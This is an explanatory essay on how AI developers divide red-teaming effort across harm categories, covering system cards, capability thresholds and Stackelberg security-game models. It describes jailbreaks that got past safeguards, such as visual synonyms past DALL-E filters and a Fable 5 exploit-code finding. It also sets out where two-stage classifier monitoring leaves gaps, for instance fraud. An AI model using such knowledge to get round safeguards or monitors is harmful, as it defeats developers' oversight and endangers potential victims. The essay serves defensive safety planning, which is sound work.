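# Dividing AI Red-Teaming Effort Across Harm Categories: What Security Games Offer

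## Red teaming, harm categories and strategic attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find and repair its weaknesses. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that stood for the United States. Computer security later adopted it, and so did AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models. Developers want to know whether somebody could get a model to help with a crime or an attack.

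An AI developer has a limited number of biologists and security experts, and limited computing power and time before a release. It has to divide these among very different dangers, such as requests for help with making a pathogen, breaking into a hospital's network or writing ten thousand convincing scam letters. The right split depends partly on how attackers behave, because they look for weak points. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a branch for problems like this, which police forces and coast guards have used to schedule patrols.

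### How people red-team a model

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out behaviour it should not show, and use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. In the third step, participants mostly write prompts, the text a user types to a model, and adjust them based on the responses.

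Either the developer's own staff or outsiders may write the prompts. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brings in outsiders because some risks take a specialist to recognise and independent testers have less reason to be lenient. Scientists, for instance, tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a class of "visual synonyms" that got sexually explicit pictures past its filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

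Software can also do the attacking. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI attack model that sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again, much as a human tester does. OpenAI trained it against a set of defending models, rewarding the attacker for each valid failure it produced and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing their tasks. On a set of scenarios new to it, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Those scenarios concerned prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email to hijack a model that is working for someone else. But *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used attack models such as GPT-Red to write prompts that tested GPT-6 Astra's willingness to help with biological, violent and cyber harm.

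Prompts of this second sort are jailbreaks, which get a model to give help its developer meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure that stops misuse, and developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), monitor for suspicious patterns over time, and ban accounts.

### Which practice counts

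A serious objection to treating all this as one activity is that there is no agreement on what red teaming is for, what it should test, who should do it or what should follow. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) report this in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found that the purpose of red teaming was often vague. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. They argue that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

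They acknowledge that they relied on what companies had published, and developers may do more than they disclose. Methods still vary, though. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts automated methods by the kind of guidance about harm each one receives and by how many attacking agents it uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially when nobody wrote down beforehand which threat the testers were looking for. This is a good reason to distrust red teaming as a certificate of safety, but a much weaker reason to stop using it to find problems to fix. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that in every case they studied, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic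 methods seemed to have missed.

They found that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Areas that take longer to attack may have gone entirely untested. So when a developer gives no instructions about where to look, effort follows ease of attack, which has no particular connection to how much damage an attack would do.

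The rest of the argument concerns a narrower practice, which Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) call safeguard red teaming in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. Human or automated testers try to get past a particular model's safeguards to obtain help with a named kind of harm, under realistic assumptions about who the attacker is, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. Wang and colleagues want the field to do more of this and less testing of models against abstract social biases or ethical principles.

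Safeguard red teaming is easy to confuse with measuring dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates the two in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A maximal capability evaluation measures how much harm the model could help with at its most powerful, before safeguards are added. A safeguard evaluation measures how much of that help an attacker can still get once the safeguards are in place. Researchers also run uplift studies, controlled trials that compare how far two groups get with a risky task when one has the model and the other has only, say, web search.

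*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra. Experts and benchmarks established that the model could find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which put it in OpenAI's highest risk class for cybersecurity. OpenAI also ran a set of cyber jailbreaks against the model, which refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A developer deciding where to put its testers needs both results, because the first roughly indicates what an attacker could gain from the model and the second how well the safeguards prevent it.

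### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a single finding in unusual detail. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave an attacker little new capability. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

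Few findings lead to a government order, but the rest of the sequence is typical. Somebody reports a weakness, the developer judges how serious it is, and engineers build a repair, which also causes some legitimate users' requests to be wrongly refused. Some findings then become tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe turning human testers' prompts into automated evaluations that OpenAI can rerun cheaply. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

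Judging seriousness is the step with the least settled method. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with four components: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The second component separates a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal jailbreak, which defeats safeguards across many different prohibited requests. This distinction matters a good deal for dividing effort, because a developer can consider each harm by itself only if separate weaknesses lead to separate harms. When one technique works across every harm category, finding it helps in all of them, whichever category's budget funded the testing.

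### Harm categories and scarce resources

A harm category is a class of misuse that a developer tests and budgets separately. There is no official list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, divides malicious use into four categories: AI-generated content for crime (scams, fraud, blackmail, intimate images made without consent), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The evidence for them differs. Scams and fraud with AI are well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Concern about biological weapons rests mainly on what models might enable. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

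The borders between categories are partly a matter of convenience. Anthropic has its cyber classifiers block phishing (deceptive messages) that delivers malicious software, but leaves fraud and scams that involve none outside their scope. The same criminal emailing the same people could fall on either side of that line, depending on whether the email carries malicious software. Attackers do not organise their work around a developer's categories, and a developer that budgets by category has to account for that.

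Specialist time is probably the hardest resource to stretch. Ahmad and colleagues say external red teaming takes a lot of time and money. They expect the specialist's job to get harder, because judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more knowledge as answers become more sophisticated. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, two lasted six or seven months before release. None came with a complete account of its cost, so it is difficult for an outsider to tell what a given amount of testing achieves.

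Automated testing eases the shortage of people but requires computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. Testing and repairs also take time and engineers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's protections. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from various teams, so their previous work had to wait or go to someone else.

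These resources are not interchangeable. A red team can move computing power from fraud to biology in an afternoon, but a virologist with a free week can't do useful work on browser exploits. The team therefore has several budgets, and it can divide only some of them among all the categories.

### Why an adaptive attacker changes the problem

A shop has a front door and a back door. Over ten years, rainwater has come in eight times at the front and twice at the back, and the owner can afford to protect only one door. The obvious choice is a flood barrier at the front. This should reduce the number of floods over the next decade to about two, because the barrier doesn't change how often water comes in at the back.

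If the same record were of burglaries, with eight break-ins at the front and two at the back, the owner might post a guard at the front. Burglars who could see the guard would go round to the back, and the owner might well have ten burglaries there in the next decade. The record accurately showed where burglars broke in when the front door had no guard, but posting one changed where they broke in.

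A model that makes mistakes about medicine will go on making them at much the same rate wherever the developer puts its testers. But people who deliberately misuse a model can adapt to its defences, and a developer that divides its effort in proportion to last year's misuse reports ignores this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem, using a model of attacks on the financial system. In the model, better detection reduces ordinary, reversible damage but deflects attackers towards irreversible damage. Once attackers are capable enough, the best detection budget is zero and all the money should go to prevention. The strength of the deflection is a parameter in the model, so the result shows what could happen but does not estimate what does.

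In the model in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), an attacker has a fixed intent and chooses only which combination of skills to use. The defender has limited capacity, and protecting against one combination does not protect against any other. For any one intent, the defender should spread its protection evenly over the combinations, since the attacker will use whichever is least protected. Across intents, the defender should put all its protection into the most common one, because attackers cannot change their intent and the model counts every intent as equally harmful. Whether to spread effort across harm categories or concentrate it on one can therefore depend on whether the categories are more like skills, which attackers switch between, or more like intents, which they mostly do not change.

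### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more decision-makers, called players, each make a choice, and the result for each depends on all their choices. Here the players are the developer, who defends, and the attacker, a person or group trying to use the model to cause harm. A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for one player. If a burglar steals £1,000 in cash, the burglar's payoff is 1,000 and the owner's is −1,000.

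In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, which makes the game easier to analyse. Many real conflicts are not zero-sum. A burglar who sells £1,000 worth of stolen stock for £300 gains less than the owner lost. In AI misuse, a fraudster may gain nearly as much as the victim loses, but an epidemic does vastly more harm than anyone gains from it. Safeguards also refuse some honest users, which harms the developer without benefiting an attacker. Even the training of GPT-Red was not strictly zero-sum, since the defending models had to finish their tasks as well as resist the attack.

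A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. The shop's guard might toss a coin each evening to decide which door to stand at. A burglar who watches for a month will learn the odds but still won't know where the guard will be on a given night. Attackers can randomise too. The analysis in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) uses attackers who either hold back or put all their effort into a single type of attack, picked at random. It is less obvious what a developer would randomise, since a classifier normally runs on every request. Choosing at random which accounts to review, or which category gets the next week of expert testing, would be closer to the guard's choice of door.

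Models of attackers and defenders might help a developer decide how to divide its effort across harm categories and the different populations of attackers behind them. The case for trying them is that every developer already makes this division, and using a model would at least require it to write down what it assumes about attackers. The main doubt is whether the attackers move as the burglar does. A fraudster who meets better fraud safeguards is unlikely to take up virology, but might well look for a new jailbreak or another company's model.

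## How AI developers divide testing effort today

Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, a long document about what the model can do, what could go wrong and how they tested it. System cards are probably the best public evidence of where testing effort goes. But developers write them partly to justify a release, and the cards contain far more about test results than about how much effort the tests took.

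### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is unusual in quantifying testing effort. It covers three models, the most capable of which is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, would need about 80 years to do that much computing. At an assumed price of $1.50 per A100 hour, the search would have cost about $1 million.

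People also tested the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, carried out several rounds of its own. OpenAI doesn't name the four organisations or give the number of testers or the hours they worked. It says it has long-standing relationships with its testers, who learn its policies and safeguards over many launches, so an hour of their time is probably more productive than an hour of a newcomer's.

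Nearly all of this effort went into two harm categories. The private testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and the criteria for what counted as one covered cybersecurity and biology. Promising jailbreaks then went to longer tests such as CyberGym, which measures whether the jailbroken model can still complete hacking tasks over hundreds of steps. OpenAI describes no equivalent long test for biology jailbreaks, so cybersecurity may well have received the larger share, but the card doesn't give the split of the 700,000 hours.

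OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Needing a new jailbreak for each exchange would make an attack slower and much more expensive. A universal jailbreak works throughout the attack and removes that obstacle, so OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that unlock a single task.

OpenAI tested differently for harms such as hate, gore and sexual content. It ran the models on a benchmark of difficult conversations representative of real use and counted how often they produced something its policies forbid. It also simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelling the results automatically. From this simulation it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, and that forbidden sexual content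 would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, an increase it judged acceptable.

A simulation like this is a sensible way to estimate what ordinary users will encounter, but it reveals much less about determined attackers, because hardly anyone in a sample of ordinary conversations is trying hard to break the model. OpenAI ran separate tests using attack strategies that adapt over a conversation, but for these other harms it reports no effort as large as the search for biological and cyber jailbreaks.

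OpenAI divides GPT-5.6's safeguards in much the same way. The model's monitoring system has two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model that can reason about the content decides whether to block the reply. A conversation about a romance scam would not normally reach the second stage, so stopping it would depend on the model's own refusals and OpenAI's other enforcement.

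### Capability thresholds

This division is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. The framework covers severe harm, which its 2025 version describes as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

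A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's rating, it explained that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. In biology, High roughly means that a model can help a novice with a known pathogen, and Critical means that it can help an expert with a new one.

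OpenAI's documents imply a rule for dividing its testing effort, though it doesn't publish a formula. When a category crosses a threshold, OpenAI builds safeguards for it, analyzes how attackers might cause harm, and has people try to break the safeguards. Other categories mostly get benchmark checks. All three GPT-5.6 models were High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI built safeguards specifically for both. None was High in self-improvement. OpenAI and outside evaluators measured that capability, but it got no comparable safeguards or search for jailbreaks.

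Three good arguments support a rule like this. If a model knows nothing useful about making a pathogen, an attacker who gets past its safeguards gains very little, so it would be a waste for a virologist to spend a month testing them. A developer can also measure capability before release, when it has no record of how people will misuse the new model. Finally, a published threshold makes it harder for a company to decide quietly, just before launch, that expensive protections are unnecessary.

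Capability is only one part of the risk. The rule doesn't directly count how many people want to commit a given crime, or how often they succeed. A very large number of small frauds could add up to a great deal of harm, but the framework doesn't track fraud, so no amount of it would push a model over a threshold. OpenAI can reasonably answer that it has other policies for fraud, and that this framework should cover only catastrophes. But OpenAI has to pay for both, and it can't use thresholds to decide how much catastrophe prevention is worth giving up to reduce fraud.

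The ratings also don't settle how to divide effort between two categories at the same level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in both biology and cybersecurity, yet its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the test cases in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. The two sets of cases differ, so protection wasn't necessarily worse in cybersecurity. But the shared High rating wouldn't have helped OpenAI decide where another week of work would do the most good.

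In practice, OpenAI has also shifted effort before concluding that a model meets a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI strengthened its protections over the following weeks, and on September 1 it said it now believed Astra met the threshold. In biology, OpenAI has started preparing for the Critical level before any of its models has reached it. For GPT-5.6 it developed six new test tasks based on possible future threats, and around the time of Astra it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders.

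### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, and the rating led to many changes beyond jailbreak testing. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model during development, monitored its internal use, and initially limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained stricter refusal behaviour that it can turn on for accounts it considers high-risk. Some of these measures are meant to stop Astra from taking harmful actions that no user asked for, so not all the money spent because of a cyber threshold goes towards stopping human attackers.

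OpenAI released two smaller models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, less than three weeks after Astra. They were rated High in cybersecurity but not Critical, and OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. All three models shared the same types of data and training, but Astra had the higher rating and got stronger protection. This is one of the clearest public examples of threshold-based allocation.

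OpenAI ran the same kind of jailbreak test on cyber, biology and violence. The biology and violence results make it doubtful that Astra's higher refusal rate in the cyber tests came from the extra effort that the Critical rating brought.

| Harmful requests refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
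| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |

Cyber improved the least, with the share of attacks that got past the model falling from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about five. For severe violence the share fell from 51.7% to 1.7%, a factor of about thirty, though the framework doesn't track violence. The most likely explanation is that most of the gain came from new training that makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks in general. GPT-6 Sol, which never reached the Critical threshold, also improved in every row.

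The older model's scores also need some care, because the attack models wrote their prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models and GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack model it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The tests left out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in normal use. The results are decent evidence that Astra itself is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but they can't show that effort aimed at cyber produced a gain specific to cyber.

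This makes it hard to divide a budget, because there is no natural way to assign the cost of such training to one category. A developer could report that it spent most of its testing budget on cyber, even if that work also greatly improved protection in other categories.

It is also hard to tell whether Astra, the most dangerous model OpenAI had released, got more jailbreak testing than its predecessor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours for one measured part of the automated work. That is well under the 700,000 hours it gave for GPT-5.6, but it covers only the computing used to run Astra, not the attack models and their helpers. OpenAI adds that newer attackers like GPT-Red find more with the same computing power. Four private organisations again tested the safeguards, but this time OpenAI doesn't say for how long.

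OpenAI followed the same pattern in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again assesses capabilities by tracked category. Both models were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating in self-improvement. The safeguards part of the card has a section on self-improvement threats, which the equivalent parts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lacked, and OpenAI increased its monitoring. Self-improvement thus got more attention after crossing a threshold, much as the rule predicts.

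Mowshowitz doubts that the new models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't sure, and says the uncertainty would worry him more if they weren't already Critical in cyber. I think this points to a weakness of thresholds, which is that when a model is close to one, a small disagreement about its abilities can decide whether a category gets a large programme of protection or keeps the one it has.

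Outside testers still covered biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a rare timetable for one such engagement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and handed in its final report on November 13, less than three weeks after it started. OpenAI released the model four days later, on November 17.

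Even so, the testers found a fault. With the system-level classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion, which means getting around the checks meant to stop people ordering dangerous genetic material. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in only one layer of the protection. The testers could easily have missed it if cyber's higher rating had drawn the biologists' time away.

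### Which harms count as categories

Developers differ in which harms they set formal thresholds for. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for the same weapons and for AI research, but listed cyber operations for investigation without a formal threshold. Anthropic still moved staff into cyber safeguards before it released Fable 5, so a developer's formal categories are an imperfect guide to where its staff work.

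The European Union has a list of its own. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
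- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also have to look for other risks on a comparable scale. Biology and cyber appear in some form on all four lists, but the lists have little else in common. Manipulation is on the EU's list and Google DeepMind's but isn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI research, which the Code covers mainly under loss of control. None of the four lists has a separate category for ordinary fraud.

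These differences can affect how much testing a harm gets. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at mass manipulation. The company with a manipulation threshold in its framework might have to build dedicated safeguards and hire people to attack them, while the other could stop after running a benchmark. Both would be following their own frameworks. The Code should narrow the gap for companies that sign it, because they have to assess manipulation whether or not their own framework mentions it.

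The Code also sets requirements for resources, which is rare in AI policy. A signatory's management must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing these risks. These resources include people, money, access to information and computing power. The teams that evaluate models must have suitable expertise and adequate support, including enough computing power and staff.

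However, the Code leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. It requires developers to have enough resources but sets no minimum budget and no ratio for dividing them between categories. A company could spend ten times as much on cyber as on manipulation, or the reverse, and still comply if it could defend its total effort for each risk. This flexibility is probably sensible, since the right split depends on the model and will change as models do.

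### What developers do not publish

The largest gap in the public record is how developers divide their budgets among harm categories. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not show how money, staff or computing power was divided between biology and cyber, let alone between those two and fraud or violence. They also omit specialist hours. The GPU hours are useful, but they measure only computing power, the part of the effort that is easiest to buy more of.

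Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. OpenAI says it omits details that could help attackers from its public summaries, and a table showing which category had the fewest testers would help them. Work shared across categories is also hard to divide among them, as Astra's refusal results suggest, and even the company may not have an exact breakdown. Developers could still publish a rough total of expert hours or give an outside auditor the breakdown in confidence.

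Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether testing effort follows the thresholds in proportion to the danger. They can see which categories get special treatment, but not whether the second most dangerous category gets half as much effort as the first or a twentieth as much.

Neither card describes a game model of the kind used to schedule patrols, and no major developer appears to have said publicly that it uses one to divide its red teaming. OpenAI does consider who attackers might be and where they would get stuck, and its argument about universal jailbreaks is about making attacks take more effort. But all of this concerns how an attacker would pursue a particular harm. The cards don't describe any attempt to work out whether stronger cyber safeguards would lead some attackers to switch to another harm category, or how the testing budget should change if they did.

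## The basic security game: targets, coverage and the best division of effort

To predict whether stronger cyber safeguards would push attackers towards another harm category, a developer needs a model of what attackers want and how they choose. The standard simple model is the Stackelberg security game, which is also used to schedule patrols. A defender commits to a division of limited resources among targets, and an attacker observes the division and then picks a target. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does.

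### Targets, coverage and payoffs

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the game in a compact form that later researchers have adopted. The defender has too few guards to protect every target, so it assigns them at random, with chosen probabilities. The coverage of target i, written xᵢ, is the probability that the defender stops an attack on it. Suppose there is one guard, who always stops an attack when present. If the guard stands at the front door on 70% of nights, the front door has coverage of 0.7 and the back door can have at most 0.3, because one guard's coverages can't add up to more than 1.

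Each target has four payoffs, two for each player. Shieh, An and colleagues, in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, a chapter about patrol planning for the US Coast Guard, give this example with two targets:

| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

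A player's expected payoff from an attack on target i is xᵢ times the covered payoff plus (1 − xᵢ) times the uncovered payoff. If the guard splits the time equally, an attack on target 1 is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0 to the attacker, and an attack on target 2 is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The attacker chooses target 2, even though target 1 offers twice the reward when unguarded, because the penalty for getting caught at target 1 is four times as large.

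The payoffs can take almost any values, as long as covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game does not have to be zero-sum, and the one described here is not.

The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender has covered it. If the attacker picks target 1, a guard at target 2 doesn't affect either side's payoff. This simplification greatly reduces the computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets, but the compact version needs only 100 coverages, one per target. Kiekintveld and colleagues showed that any set of coverages within the limits can be produced by a random schedule.

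### What counts as a solution

The defender moves first by choosing the coverages. The attacker then learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender can predict how the attacker would respond to each set of coverages, so it chooses the set that leads to the best result for itself.

Game theorists call the outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines it by three conditions: the defender chooses the best coverages given how the attacker will respond, the attacker chooses the best target given those coverages, and if several targets are equally good for the attacker, he picks the one that is best for the defender.

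The two-target example shows why that tie-breaking rule is harmless, even though an attacker has no reason to favour the defender. With one guard, the attacker is indifferent between the targets when target 1 has coverage of 5/11, or about 0.45, and target 2 has the other 0.55. An attack on either is then worth 0.36 to the attacker, but the defender expects 0.64 from an attack on target 1 and 2.27 from an attack on target 2. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets 2.27.

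A defender who doesn't want to rely on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favor can raise the coverage of target 1 to 0.46. An attack on target 1 is then worth 0.32 to the attacker and an attack on target 2 is worth 0.38, so the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets 2.18. A smaller increase in coverage would bring the defender's payoff closer to 2.27. The tie-breaking rule simply lets us write that payoff as 2.27 instead of "arbitrarily close to 2.27".

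Ties matter because they are common in good solutions. If one target were clearly the most attractive, the defender could usually gain by moving coverage to it from targets the attacker was ignoring, until a second target became just as attractive.

### Why it can pay to commit

A defender can gain by letting the attacker see its plan. Conitzer (2016) explains why with a small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The leader chooses Up or Down, the follower chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

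| | Left | Right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which gives it one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can see this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader instead makes a binding commitment to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, the follower still slightly prefers Right, and the leader expects 2.49. As the probability of Down falls toward 0.5, the leader's expected payoff approaches 2.5.

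The commitment has to be binding. If the leader only announced Down, it would be tempted to switch to Up at the last moment, and the follower would expect this and play Left.

The guard in the Coast Guard example faces a similar temptation. Suppose the defender and attacker choose at the same time and play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The guard's coverage is the same as before, 0.45 and 0.55. But the attacker can no longer always attack target 2, because the guard would then always stay there and leave target 1 open. The attacker has to randomise, striking target 1 with probability 0.68, and the defender's expected payoff falls from 2.27 to 1.16. So the defender gains from commitment only because it can steer the attacker towards the target where an attack is better for the defender.

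Korzhyk and colleagues note that being able to commit to a strategy never leaves a defender worse off in equilibrium, because the defender could always commit to its Nash strategy. They also proved that the best strategy to commit to is itself a Nash strategy in a large class of security games, including those in which each guard covers one target at a time. In these games, a defender can use the same coverages whether or not attackers are watching. The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, which is a worry for AI developers because a single universal jailbreak could open several harm categories.

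In a zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by committing to a strategy first. When the attacker is indifferent between two targets, the defender is too, so steering the attacker toward one of them doesn't help.

### A worked example with three harm categories

The example that follows is illustrative. Its numbers are round figures that make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real harm.

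A developer tests for three kinds of misuse, and a successful attack causes a loss of 100 in biology, 40 in cyber or 10 in fraud. The developer has a total coverage of 1 to divide among the three categories. It could stop every attack in one category, or half the attacks in each of two. The game is zero-sum, and a stopped attack is worth nothing to either side. If Lᵢ is the loss from a successful attack in category i and xᵢ is the coverage of that category, the expected loss from an attempt there is Lᵢ(1 − xᵢ). The attacker picks the category with the largest expected loss, and the developer tries to minimize that loss.

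Kiekintveld and colleagues have a method for finding the best division that is easy to follow by hand. It starts with no coverage anywhere. The attacker would choose biology and cause a loss of 100, so the first coverage goes there. Once biology has 0.6, its expected loss has fallen to 40, the same as cyber's. Adding more coverage to biology alone would then achieve nothing, because the attacker would choose cyber. The remaining 0.4 therefore has to be split so that the two expected losses stay equal. Cyber needs two and a half times as much of this remainder as biology, because a successful attack on biology causes two and a half times the loss, so each unit of coverage there removes more.

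The coverage runs out when

100(1 − x₁) = 40(1 − x₂), with x₁ + x₂ = 1.

This gives biology coverage of 0.71 and cyber 0.29, so an attack on either has an expected loss of 28.6. An attack on fraud causes a loss of only 10 even with no coverage, so the attacker has no reason to choose it and the developer no reason to cover it.

Dividing coverage in proportion to loss would give biology 0.67, cyber 0.27 and fraud 0.07. The developer should then expect an attack on biology, with an expected loss of 33.3. The coverage on fraud is wasted, because the attacker would not choose fraud even if it had no coverage.

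### The same losses without an attacker

Suppose the same three losses come from accidents, and the three kinds are equally frequent whatever the developer does. To minimise the average loss, the developer should put all its effort into biology, where coverage always saves the most. The lowest possible average loss is then (0 + 40 + 10)/3 = 16.7. But if the losses really come from an adaptive attacker, the attacker will switch to cyber and cause a loss of 40.

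| Division (biology, cyber, fraud) | Loss if accidents are equally frequent | Loss against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| All on biology (1, 0, 0) | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| Equalised (0.71, 0.29, 0) | 22.4 | 28.6 |
| Proportional to loss (0.67, 0.27, 0.07) | 24.0 | 33.3 |
| Equal shares (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 33.3 | 66.7 |

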